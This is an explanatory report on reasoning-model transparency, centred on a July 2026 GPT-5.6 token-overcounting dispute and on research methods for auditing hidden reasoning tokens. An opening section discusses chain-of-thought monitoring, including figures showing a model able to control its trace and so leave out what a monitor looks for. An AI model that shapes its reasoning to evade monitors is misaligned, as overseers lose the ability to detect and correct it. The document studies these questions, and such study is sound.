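- OpenAI has committed not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its leading models. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, it also promised to report how well each new model can control its own trace, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- With Astra, OpenAI added that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well aligned. It gave no figure for the limit and said it would share more in the coming months.
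- Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was continuing its practice of not training on the model's reasoning.

The reporting promise has already been useful. In its first study, OpenAI asked 13 models to follow instructions about their traces, such as avoiding certain words, and none succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes system card figures for traces of about 1,000 tokens, on which Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with Astra's level of control could leave out what a monitor is looking for, and without the promise outsiders might not have learned of the increase.

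The promises not to train on reasoning are harder to rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they did so by accident. It's also unclear whether such a promise covers length. A penalty for every token changes the trace without grading its content, so a company could cut reasoning to save money and still claim to have kept its promise. The repair that Anwar and colleagues propose raises the opposite problem, because it trains the trace directly to make it more readable. They present it as an addition to current protections. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* warns against using its two measures as training goals, since a model could learn to score well without revealing more. Anwar and colleagues used those measures only for evaluation.

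Another dispute is over whether a company should commit to a result, such as a minimum level of monitorability, or rule out designs that let a model reason without words. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a commenter argues for ruling out such designs. Once a company has paid to train a model, the commenter expects staff to argue over whether the test results are bad enough to hold it back. Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much reasoning their designs could allow outside the trace.

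Outsiders still can't easily compare AI companies' records on reasoning transparency. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how often monitors detect problems, and how much the trace improves detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four. The paper also recommends that developers give third parties access to the reasoning itself, which would make token audits easier.

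## The GPT-5.6 token-count dispute of July 2026

Customers can compare the token counts in their usage records even when they can't read the reasoning. In July 2026, several OpenAI customers found that their records for GPT-5.6 showed output totals many times higher than the reasoning and answers in the same records could explain. Nearly all the evidence comes from records they posted on OpenAI's developer forum.

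### A chess move for seven dollars

A customer with the username Ben_B started the thread *Gpt-5.6*. He runs ChessBench, a site where language models play chess against each other. Each of his requests gives a model a position and asks for one move, so the visible answer is about four tokens long. On July 11, two days after OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, the family's mid-sized model, Terra, answered one request with `d1d4`. The usage record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens and 466,818 output tokens.

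At Terra's price of $15 per million tokens, the reasoning and answer together should have cost $0.32, but the total in the record cost $7.00.

To find out which number OpenAI used for billing, Ben_B added up the output totals of all his GPT-5.6 calls and multiplied them by the list prices:

| Model | Reported output tokens | Price per million | Expected charge | Charge on OpenAI's dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
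| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,747,903 | $30 | $112.437 | $112.437 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13,856,978 | $15 | $207.855 | $207.855 |

The charges matched the high totals to a tenth of a cent, so OpenAI was billing from those totals. Ben_B had paid about $320 for output over two days, but he calculated from the reasoning counts and the visible answers that the correct cost was about $36. His input charges looked right to him.

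### Counting the same tokens again

GPT-5.6 returns its reasoning in blocks, which the API calls reasoning items. The chess move had 41 of them. The customers concluded that a counter was adding the running total of reasoning tokens after every item instead of only the new tokens.

Suppose a model generates *R* reasoning tokens in *k* items of equal length. After item *i*, the running total is *iR*/*k*. Adding up all the running totals gives

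(*R*/*k*) × (1 + 2 + … + *k*) = *R*(*k* + 1)/2

When the request finishes, the API adds the correct count as well, which is *R* plus the tokens in the visible answer, *v*:

billed output = *R*(*k* + 1)/2 + *R* + *v* = *R*(*k* + 3)/2 + *v*

For example, with three items of 500 tokens each, the running totals are 500, 1,000 and 1,500, which add up to 3,000. The correct count of 1,500 is then added to that sum, so the customer pays for 4,500 reasoning tokens instead of 1,500.

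Ben_B's first formula left out the extra *R*. It came within 7% on his five largest calls but missed by a median of 32% across all 710. Adding *R* reduced the median error to 2.6%. Another customer, dogleg, then tested the formula with a chess request to Luna, the smallest model in the family. Luna used 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven items and gave a four-token answer:

3,624 × (7 + 3)/2 + 4 = 18,124

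The API reported exactly 18,124. The perfect match is partly luck, because 3,624 doesn't divide evenly by seven, so the items can't all have been the same length. But the pattern is very regular. Ben_B estimated that an item holds about 512 tokens. If we assume 518, with a shorter last item, the calculation is within 0.1% of every GPT-5.6 record in the thread that has more than one item. For the seven-dollar chess move, it gives 466,892 tokens, 74 too many.

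Because the items have a nearly fixed length, longer reasoning means more items, and each new item adds a larger running total. With 512-token items, *k* is about *R*/512, and the formula becomes

billed reasoning ≈ *R*²/1,024 + 3*R*/2

The squared term dominates when the reasoning is long:

| Reasoning tokens generated | Items | Reasoning tokens billed | Billed tokens per token generated |
|---|---|---|---|
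| 512 | 1 | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 7,168 | 3.5 |
| 8,192 | 16 | 77,824 | 9.5 |
| 16,384 | 32 | 286,720 | 17.5 |

Between the last two rows, the amount of reasoning doubles and the overcharge grows by a factor of 3.9. Customers who chose high effort for hard problems therefore lost the most.

### Whether the extra tokens were real

One possible innocent explanation for the high totals is that GPT-5.6 wrote many attempts in parallel and discarded all but one, while the reasoning field covered only the attempt it kept. In that case, OpenAI would have generated all the tokens it billed, and the complaint would be about poor disclosure.

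One of dogleg's tests counts against this. He sent Luna a request with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. The model stopped at exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens without answering. The API marked the response as incomplete and reported 273,250 output tokens, almost 17 times the limit. The formula without the final *R* gives 270,336, which makes sense if the API adds the correct count only when a request finishes.

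Ben_B argued that the limit would have stopped the model much earlier if it had generated 273,250 tokens. He had previously accused OpenAI of ignoring output limits but withdrew that claim after seeing this result. The test isn't quite conclusive, because OpenAI could have applied the limit to each parallel attempt separately, although its documentation describes a limit on everything the model generates.

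Ben_B had also timed his requests. The output totals implied that his worst call had produced about 2,000 tokens per second for 226 seconds, while the reasoning counts implied speeds of 60 to 92 tokens per second across all 715 of his GPT-5.6 calls by then. The time a call took was closely correlated with its reasoning count, at 0.92. However, parallel attempts could produce many tokens in a short time, so the timing alone doesn't rule them out.

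The formula is better evidence, because discarded attempts would vary in length and there is no reason they should add up to the running totals of the attempt the model kept.

The older GPT-5.5 served as a control. Across 1,269 of Ben_B's calls to it, made with the same kind of request, the output total typically equaled the reasoning count. On July 20, a third customer compared the two models directly, with 93 input tokens and the same output limit for each:

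| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Reasoning tokens | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Output tokens | 4,096 | 18,586 |
| Charge | $0.123345 | $0.558045 |

Neither model gave an answer, and the customer had expected equal charges. The test doesn't depend on Ben_B's software or records, and it shows that the fault was still there 11 days after the launch.

The fault doesn't seem to have affected every request to GPT-5.6. A record in another forum thread, apparently from the same model family, lists 21,515 reasoning tokens and 30,607 output tokens. With the fault, the total would have been close to 500,000. Ben_B and dogleg both used background mode, in which the API works on a request without keeping the connection open, and this may have contributed. But GPT-5.5 reported correct totals in background mode, so the trigger remains unclear.

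### Sixteen million tokens on one query

*GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens* describes a much larger loss. A customer sent Sol, the largest model in the family, a mathematics question at maximum effort with a limit of 128,000 output tokens. According to the customer, the reasoning stopped at the limit, but OpenAI charged for 16 million tokens, or about $250. The customer says the same thing happened on several hundred calls and cost thousands of dollars in total.

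One participant in that thread insisted that this was a very different problem from Ben_B's. The arithmetic suggests that it was the same one. A response that stops at 128,000 tokens has 250 items of 512 tokens, so the formula for an unfinished request gives

128,000 × (250 + 1)/2 = 16,064,000

The price also fits. The customer had chosen OpenAI's slower flex tier, which charges half of Sol's normal rate, so 16 million tokens cost $240. The correct charge for 128,000 tokens would have been $1.92. The customer gave only round figures, though, so this report is weaker evidence than the chess records.

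### The claim about older models

Ben_B also says OpenAI charged him double for reasoning by o1, o3-mini and GPT-5.4 nano. These models return all their reasoning in one item, so *k* = 1 and the formula gives 2*R* + *v*. OpenAI's usage export for May 2026 listed 25.4 million output tokens for his o3-mini calls, while his records showed 12.4 million. For GPT-5.4 nano, the figures were 11.7 million and 5.8 million. He estimated that OpenAI had overcharged him by about $80 that month for the older models.

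Some of his ratios don't match his totals. He gives a ratio of 2.01 for o1, but his totals of 778,989 and 335,944 give 2.32. For o4-mini, which he offered as an example of correct billing, he gives 1.01, but the totals give 1.32. His ratios may be medians of the ratios for individual calls, or the export may include calls that are missing from his own records.

At first he thought that OpenAI had overcharged for the three models since their release. Later he reported that o3 had switched from correct to inflated totals within four minutes on May 29, although his software hadn't changed, and that every model he ran the next day was affected, including some that were correct at other times. If so, the cause was probably an intermittent problem on OpenAI's servers, and the losses on older models may be smaller than he first feared. Nobody else in the thread posted records for these models, and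 OpenAI didn't confirm the claim.

### OpenAI's response

An OpenAI representative who signs as Mark G. asked the customers for request IDs and timestamps. Ben_B supplied ten, dogleg added two, and Mark G. passed the case to a specialized support team. Ben_B asked about it the following week but got no explanation. According to a later post, the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had looked into the matter and "made some improvements", but the post didn't describe them.

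As of August 3, OpenAI had not explained the output totals in the thread or promised refunds for them. The customer with the $250 query was still asking for a refund on August 26 and said that OpenAI had closed every support ticket. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) had no entry on the subject up to August 7, though it lists minor fixes, such as one to image inputs in March. OpenAI may have corrected the counter and refunded customers privately.

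OpenAI added monthly spending limits on July 22, which make requests fail once a customer reaches the limit. On July 30 it cut the prices of Luna and Terra, which it attributed to greater efficiency, according to Axios. *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026) announced a temporary cut for Sol on August 21. OpenAI linked none of these changes to the dispute, but the price cuts make it harder to tell from a lower bill whether the fault is gone, so customers would have to check the token counts again.

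Google handled a billing error of its own more openly in April 2026. In *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)*, its staff posted a numbered list of tasks and updated the status of each. They had emailed the affected customers and were still working out the corrections. They also confirmed that spending caps did not account for the overcharged amount, which is a reason not to rely on such caps when the count may be wrong.

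### The cache-billing bug

OpenAI responded much faster to another GPT-5.6 billing fault, which concerned input. GPT-5.6 was the first OpenAI model family with a separate charge for storing input for reuse (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

In *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, a customer posted the record of a request with 4,583 input tokens. It listed 3,945 tokens as read from the cache and 4,580 as written to it. These add up to 8,525, so most of the prompt was counted in both categories. Cache writes are priced at 1.25 times the normal input rate, and cache reads at a tenth of it. If OpenAI charged for both counts in full, the input cost as much as about 6,120 ordinary input tokens. If it had charged the write rate only for tokens that weren't read from the cache, the input would have cost as much as about 1,190.

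OpenAI replied that this was a bug in accounting for certain types of requests, and that it had fixed the bug and would calculate refunds for requests made since the launch. Ben_B dates the reply to July 10, one day after the launch. He asked whether the same review covered his inflated output totals, but the thread shows no answer. OpenAI's reply therefore confirms that its accounting for GPT-5.6 had a fault at launch, but it doesn't confirm the fault he found.

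### An error without a motive

The error in the output totals looks like a programming mistake, even though a provider profits when it bills for tokens its model never generated. A company trying to pad its bills probably wouldn't print the correct reasoning count beside the false total, or charge for more tokens than the customer's limit allowed.

OpenAI also made a mistake in its customers' favor when it undercounted most users' consumption during the launch week of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026). After OpenAI corrected the error, users reached their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol than in the week before. OpenAI didn't charge them for the difference, and it reset subscribers' usage once as an apology.

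Financial incentives may still affect how soon a company notices a billing error. Undercounting loses it money, whereas the extra revenue from overcounting can look like strong demand after a launch. But the cache-billing bug also brought in extra revenue, and OpenAI fixed it almost immediately, so these cases don't show that it is slower to correct errors that benefit it.

### If OpenAI had reported only a total

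Customers found both faults by comparing numbers OpenAI had reported in the same record. Without the reasoning count, Ben_B would have seen only 466,818 output tokens and a four-character move. He would probably have concluded that GPT-5.6 thinks far too long about chess, which is overprovision, when the problem was overcharging. He might then have lowered the effort setting, and the sharp drop in his bill would have seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

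He would still have seen that the total exceeded his limit of 128,000 tokens in 31 of his 710 calls (4.4%), and that the apparent speed of 2,000 tokens per second was suspicious. But he couldn't have used either sign to work out how many tokens the model had really generated, so he couldn't have calculated that OpenAI owed him about $284. If the bill had only been doubled, as he alleges for o1, he probably would have seen neither sign.

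One subscriber posted a list of credits used with ChatGPT and its tools. The entries for June ranged from 117 to 315 credits, but on July 24 the subscriber used 1,013 in four hours. Another subscriber estimated that a task on Sol used 8.6 times as much of the allowance as the same task on Claude Opus 4.8, and said that OpenAI's support staff had called this intended. A participant who checked thought that the counting fault didn't affect Codex. The cause can't be determined from the subscribers' totals, because an inflated count, longer reasoning and a less generous allowance would all use up credits faster.

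Itemized records help most if customers save them for each request. A participant in *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2* points out that OpenAI's usage exports contain no request IDs and only give each model's total tokens over intervals of at least a minute. Ben_B could test his formula because he had kept about 23,000 responses.

Such records can also show that the provider billed correctly. In *GPT-5.6 Luna costs ~96% more than GPT-5.4 mini*, a customer found that six-turn conversations cost almost twice as much on the newer model and suspected a fault in OpenAI's caching. The customer used the usage records to calculate the cost of 26 test runs and got $1.879371, while OpenAI had billed $1.879372. Another participant still thought that OpenAI's system was failing to reuse stored text. More tests showed that the customer's own program caused the problem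 by changing the instructions at the start of each request, so the stored copy no longer matched. After the customer fixed this and limited how much material the program retrieved, Luna cost 16.7% more than the older model.

In other cases, a mismatch shows that something went wrong but not what. *Batch API charged $212 for gpt-5.4-pro with zero completed results* describes a set of jobs from April 2026 that returned no results and reported zero output tokens. OpenAI charged $212.40 for them. Its activity export listed more than 2 million output tokens and 98 requests, although the customer had submitted only 34. The model may have generated those tokens during automatic retries. If so, the count would be correct, and the question would be whether customers should pay for output that OpenAI failed to deliver.

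Comparing fields exposes a miscount only if the same fault doesn't affect both. If the faulty counter had also supplied the GPT-5.6 reasoning count, the chess record would have shown about 466,000 reasoning tokens and a four-token answer, and the numbers would have been consistent. Ben_B would have had only the output limits and his stopwatch as evidence, and finding the true count would have required the reasoning trace or OpenAI's internal logs.

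## Attempts to audit token counts from outside

If the same fault affects every number in a usage record, customers need another way to check the reasoning count. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several token audits to do this.

### What an auditor can't see

An outside auditor starts with only the prompt, the answer and the reported count. Resending the prompt and comparing the counts does little to verify the reported one, because token use varies so much from run to run.

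A complete audit would have to show that the trace contains as many tokens as the provider billed, and that the model generated them while working on the customer's request. Without the second check, a provider could make up a shortfall with filler that cost it almost nothing. Even a complete audit would detect only overcharging. It would miss overprovision, in which the model does generate the billed tokens but uses more than the request needs.

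### Sampling a trace without reading it

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit by a trusted third party that never sees the full trace. The provider first commits to the trace by handing over a code that it can't later match to a different text. The customer then picks random parts of the trace for checking.

Take a trace of 2,560 tokens, which the provider divides into ten blocks of 256:

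1. The provider converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using software that the auditor chooses. It joins each token's embedding to the embedding of its block. The result is the token's fingerprint.
2. The provider computes a hash of each fingerprint, a short code that changes if the fingerprint does. It pads the list to 4,096 hashes, the next power of two, and combines them in pairs until a single hash remains. This structure is called a hash tree, and the provider gives the final hash, the root, to the auditor.
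3. The customer picks three blocks and about 26 tokens in each. For every chosen token, the provider sends the fingerprint and the 12 neighboring hashes that the auditor needs to recompute the root. If the result matches, the token belongs to the trace the provider committed to.
4. Two small neural networks score the sampled blocks from 0 to 1. One estimates how well the chosen tokens fit their block, and the other how well the block fits the answer. In the simpler version of the audit, the trace passes if both average scores are above 0.6.
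5. If the trace fails, the customer picks one more block, and continues until a round passes or all ten blocks have had their turn. If no round passes, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer can ask to see the text.

The first round exposes about 3% of the tokens. The hash tree keeps the provider from changing the trace after learning which tokens the customer picked, and from billing for more tokens than the tree contains. The tree can't show whether the text is real reasoning, so the audit relies on the two scores to check that.

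Sun and colleagues report a detection rate of up to 94.7%, averaged over several kinds of padding, in a test where fabricated tokens outnumbered genuine ones by three to one. A customer in that situation would pay four times the correct price for reasoning. When the provider forged 10% of the tokens, the audit detected it only 40.1% of the time. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider gains less from small forgeries, but 10% of a large company's annual bill is still a lot of money.

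The network that compares blocks with the answer also misjudged 12.1% of genuine samples, and the one that compares tokens with their block misjudged 17.1%. Some of these mistakes are understandable, because reasoning models often try approaches that fail, and a block from such an attempt may have little in common with the answer. A language model that could read the misjudged genuine blocks also failed to recognize 36.7% of them as reasoning that supported the answer.

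The repeated rounds protect honest providers from some of these errors, but they also give a padded trace up to eight chances to pass. With 256-token blocks, the customer had to check an average of 38% of the blocks in an honest trace.

The audit also reveals some information about the hidden reasoning. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct blocks of mathematical reasoning from the exposed tokens and embeddings, the results were close to the originals in meaning but shared little of their wording. A provider that hides its traces to prevent distillation might still object, since a rival could perhaps train on a good paraphrase.

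### Predicting the length of the reasoning

A second auditing system, PALACE, needs no access to the trace. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer.

A program first sorts the prompt into one of four subjects and loads a version of the predictor trained for that subject. The predictor reads the prompt and answer, along with their lengths, writes out some reasoning of its own and gives a number. The researchers trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, and rewarded each prediction by its relative error:

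reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted count − true count| / true count)

If the true count is 2,000 tokens, a prediction of 1,500 earns a reward of 0.75. In an audit, PALACE builds a range around its prediction and flags any reported count outside it.

Wang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true count. These are the results for a predictor with 1.5 billion parameters:

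| Subject | Correct predictions | Error in the total for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 88.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 58.4% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 16.7% |

The high score for general reasoning is partly due to the test data. About three fifths of those traces had between 500 and 1,100 tokens, so a predictor that always guessed 800 would be right about half the time. In mathematics, the middle three fifths of traces ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. A simple predictor that used only the lengths of the prompt and answer was correct on 67.9% of the general questions but only 27.1% of the mathematical ones. PALACE therefore learns something from the content of a mathematical problem, but not enough to settle a dispute about a single request, because more than a third of accurate mathematics bills would look wrong with a 33% tolerance.

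The errors in the right-hand column are smaller because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out over many requests. With an error of 6.7% for mathematics, an auditor should be able to detect a provider adding 30% to every bill, but not one adding 5%. PALACE is therefore better suited to checking a month's usage than a single answer.

PALACE also can't distinguish overcharging from overprovision, because a count that is unusually high for its question looks suspicious even if it is correct.

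To train the predictor, the auditor needs prompts, answers and traces from the provider's models. Wang and colleagues expect providers to release this data and certify that it is genuine. A new model or a different effort setting could change how long the reasoning usually is, so the provider would probably have to release new data fairly often.

### Accumulating evidence over many answers

The third audit deals with text the customer can read. Even then the count is open to dispute, because a model can write the same words with different sequences of tokens, and a provider could report a longer sequence than the model used. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a statistical test for this. (Artola Velasco is also the lead author of the market model discussed earlier.)

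The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts and notes the number of tokens it reports for each answer. The auditor also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. From these, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly the same text. The difference is the evidence from that answer:

*E* = reported tokens − estimated tokens

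The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ*E*)

The parameter λ determines how much a single answer can change the score. The auditor flags the provider as soon as the score exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If the provider is honest, *E* is zero on average, so the game is fair and the gambler still has $1 on average at any later point. In a fair game without borrowing, the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An honest provider therefore has at most a 5% chance of being falsely flagged, no matter how long the audit continues. An auditor who repeated an ordinary 5% significance test after every answer would raise far more false alarms. The guarantee holds only if λ is small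 enough that the score can't become negative, just as the gambler can't borrow.

For a small Llama model, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If the provider reports three extra tokens on every answer and the auditor's estimates are perfect, the score grows by a factor of 1.21 with each answer and passes 20 at the sixteenth. With one extra token per answer, it passes 20 at the forty-fifth.

Actual estimates are noisy, so the number of answers needed varies. In simulations with models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, the audit detected dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It raised no false alarms in 150 runs on honest providers, each with up to 100 answers.

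This test is far more sensitive than the other two, since it can detect a few extra tokens per answer. But it requires the model's probabilities, which hardly anyone can get unless the model is open-weight. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that regulators could require access, and cite a provision of the EU's AI Act that lets authorities see the source code of high-risk systems when other checks are insufficient. The test also requires the text, so it could cover hidden reasoning only if the provider let the auditor read the trace.

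The audit can use old records. If customers save their answers and the reported token counts, an auditor can check them later, so a provider that misreported its counts could still be caught even if it stopped when it heard about the audit.

### Evidence supplied by the provider

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that all three audits can accept inflated counts because the provider supplies the evidence.

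| Audit | What the provider supplies | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | the committed trace and its embeddings | the trace is long enough and looks relevant |
| PALACE | the answer and the training data | the count is plausible for this prompt and answer |
| Statistical test | the reported tokens | the counts are consistent with the model on average |

Each audit tests something related to the token count and infers the count from it. A pass is therefore weak evidence against determined cheating, although a financial auditor who had to rely on a company's own ledgers would have a similar problem.

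The audits could still be good at catching mistakes, because a provider with faulty billing software isn't trying to make its evidence match the wrong count. A hash tree for the seven-dollar chess move, for example, would have contained less than a twentieth of the output tokens OpenAI billed. PALACE could also detect errors of that size, despite its rough predictions.

*Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) similarly says that commitments in general support later audits but don't prove that a provider ran the model faithfully. It argues that verification has to be built into the whole system, because a check added at the billing stage comes too late.

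### Metering, proof and re-execution

Stronger audits would use evidence that the provider can't influence. Hoque and colleagues name trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs and re-execution by a third party as possible sources, though they didn't implement any of them.

**Trusted hardware** is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement of which program is running there. One option is to put only a token counter in this area, which signs a receipt for the number of tokens that pass through it. The provider can't change the receipt afterward.

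Such a receipt certifies the quantity of text but not where it came from. If the provider submits 6,000 tokens, the meter certifies 6,000, whether the model just wrote them or the provider took them from a file. This matters less with visible text, because the customer can read what the meter counted. With hidden reasoning, the receipt has to cover the computation that produced the text as well as the text itself.

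A provider can achieve this by running the whole model in trusted hardware. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 chips. It also notes that only certain NVIDIA chips offer this protection for AI models, so companies using other chips, such as Google's, might have to redesign their data centers. Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

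**Cryptographic proofs** let anyone check a token count without relying on a chipmaker. The provider first commits to a particular model. For each response, it generates a mathematical proof that this model produced this answer and token count from this prompt. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation, and the model's parameters stay secret.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. Existing proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips are fastest with rounded fractions, whose last digits can vary from run to run. Guo and colleagues say this makes the systems impractical for commercial services.

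**Re-execution** means that a third party checks a recorded trace by running it through a copy of the model. The model can process existing text in parallel, which is faster than generating it one token at a time, and the checker can see whether the model would plausibly have produced each recorded token. Generating a new trace and looking for an exact match would be a poor test, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then the rest of the trace.

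Re-execution shows that a trace is consistent with the model. It requires hardware that can run the model and access to both the model and the trace, the two things companies like OpenAI most want to protect. Re-execution is much easier for customers of third-party hosts that run open-weight models and return the full reasoning.

| Method | What it can prove | Main cost | Whom the customer must trust |
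|---|---|---|---|
| Token counter in trusted hardware | how many tokens the provider submitted | protected hardware for the counter | the chipmaker, and the provider for the origin of the text |
| Whole model in trusted hardware | that an approved model generated the billed tokens | about 20% on H100 chips, and a limited choice of chips | the chipmaker |
| Cryptographic proof | that the committed model's computation led to the answer and count | far more computation than the response itself | nobody for the calculation itself |
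| Re-execution | that the trace is consistent with the model | another pass through the text, and access to the model | the third party |

### Proving a random sample of responses

Two research prototypes from 2026 are designed to reduce the computation that proofs require. In the first, by Guo and colleagues, the provider generates proofs for only a small random sample of its responses.

With every response, the provider commits to the numerical scores from which the model chose each token. The auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary customer's and asks for a proof only after the response arrives. The provider must then recompute the response with a high-precision version of the committed model and prove how far the two sets of scores differ. A cheaper substitute model causes much larger differences than the small ones from rounding.

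The sample can be small even if the test misses most dishonest responses. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test recognizes only 1% of those. After *N* audited requests, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.01)^*N*

With 3,000 requests, the chance of catching the provider is about 95%. To avoid false accusations, Guo and colleagues would tolerate up to three suspicious responses among 3,000 audited in a day. That rule lowers the chance of catching the provider to about 35% per day, but detection is still almost certain within a month.

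Recording and committing to the scores slowed the service by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the response it covered. At the upper end, 3,000 proofs take as much running time as 2.7 million ordinary responses. That is about 0.3% of the daily work of a service that answers a billion requests a day, but more than twice the daily work of one that answers a million. Sampling therefore suits the largest providers much better than small hosts, unless the auditor is willing to wait longer for a result.

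The prototype's ability to detect false token counts remains untested. Guo and colleagues left overreporting out of their experiments because they argue mathematically that it is a special case of running a different model. They present the system as an alternative to trusted hardware, but the prototype produces its proofs in a protected area of an ordinary processor. It therefore does not need special AI chips but still requires trust in a chipmaker.

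The method also assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't recognize the auditor. It would probably miss a billing fault that affected one request in 10,000.

### Following a bill through an agent's calls

The second prototype, TokenProv, covers cases where the customer doesn't deal directly with the model's provider. For example, an agent may make several calls through a broker, a company that passes each call to a provider and sends the customer a single bill.

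Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that a bill can be wrong even if every receipt on it is genuine. Suppose an agent makes one call that costs $2 and another that costs $0.50. If the broker lists the first receipt twice and leaves out the second, the customer pays $4 instead of $2.50. An auditor who checked each receipt separately and added up the charges would find nothing wrong.

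With TokenProv, the customer first signs limits, such as which models the agent may use, how many calls it may make and how much it may spend. Whenever a call passes from one company to another, both sign a record of it. The auditor then matches each call that a provider accepted with exactly one receipt, and recalculates the total. Either company can submit its copy of a record directly to the auditor, so the broker can't hide a call just by leaving it off the bill. But if the broker and provider both withhold their copies, the auditor may never learn of the call.

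Each receipt lists the number of reasoning tokens separately. The provider can use trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof to connect that number to the actual computation. If it uses a proof, it commits to a record of the computation when it issues the receipt, but has to produce the proof only if an auditor asks.

With the prototype issuing signed receipts without full proofs, the system processed between 94.4% and 107.4% as many requests as it did without the prototype, and each request took 54 to 66 milliseconds more processing. A signature shows who reported a token count and that nobody has altered it since, but the count may still be false. In a separate test with eight calls, postponing a limited form of proof reduced the time spent while the customer waits from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The provider must still produce the proof later for any call an auditor selects.

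Du and colleagues also sent the auditor 1,600 fraudulent queries with valid signatures, and it rejected them all. The researchers acknowledge that a correctly billed job may still contain redundant calls.

Both prototypes require providers to change how they run their models, so customers can't install either on their own. Neither requires providers to show customers the reasoning, so a provider that hides its traces to prevent distillation could still use one to support its bills.

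### Asking fifteen services for longer answers

A provider can also report every token correctly and still increase the bill by secretly making its answers longer. An audit of the count would find nothing wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, developed a test for this that needs no help from the provider. (They are a different team from the one behind the price study.)

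The test relies on diminishing returns. A model stops writing when it generates a special end-of-text token. Interference that lengthens its answers makes this token much less likely, but further interference lowers its probability only slightly more. If a service is already padding its answers, a customer who asks for a longer one should therefore see a smaller increase than usual.

The auditor sends each of 20 questions twice, as separate requests, once as it stands and once with a request for a longer answer. The relative increase is

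increase = (longer answer − normal answer) / (normal answer + 1)

with both answers measured in tokens. A question scores 0 if the increase is more than 60%, 1 if the answer grows by 60% or less, and 2 if it doesn't grow at all. Here are three invented results:

| Normal answer | Answer after asking for more | Increase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 250 tokens | 149% | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,300 tokens | 30% | 1 |
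| 1,000 tokens | 950 tokens | none | 2 |

The auditor adds up the three highest scores among the 20 questions and flags the service if the sum is 3 or more. The three results in the table would be just enough to flag it if none of the other questions scored above 0. Using only the highest scores helps catch a service that pads only some requests.

Chen and colleagues tried the test on four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, padded in five ways. The detection rate averaged 85.1% across services that pad anywhere from none to all of their requests, so it understates how well the test works when padding is frequent. With 50 questions instead of 20, the average rose to 94.4%. But every kind of padding in the main experiments made answers at least ten times as long on average, and a service that added only 20% might be much harder to catch.

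The false alarm rate averaged below 2% whether the model had no standing instructions, a safety instruction, or the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." But that last instruction raised the rate to 7.30% for one of the four models. This is a concern because instructions like it are very common and have nothing to do with padding.

The researchers then tested 15 unnamed third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's GPT models. An earlier audit that Chen and colleagues cite had already found that some commercial gateways secretly substituted other models, and that bills deviated by up to 62.8%.

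The new test flagged 7 of the 15 services:

| Advertised model | Services tested | Services flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 1 |
| Codex auto-review | 1 | 0 |

At a 2% false-alarm rate, we would expect fewer than one flag among 15 honest services, so seven is far more than chance would explain. But that rate comes from four open-weight models, and the researchers didn't adjust the test for GPT models. Six of the seven flagged services scored 3, the lowest score that triggers a flag. All four GPT-4o mini services scored 0, while 7 of the 11 services that advertised other models were flagged. Those other models may simply respond less to a request for a longer answer, especially since all the questions were multiple choice.

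The model may not fully explain the scores, because one of the two services that sold GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 and the other scored 0. Sending the same questions to OpenAI's own API would help show how much of the result comes from the models and how much from the resellers.

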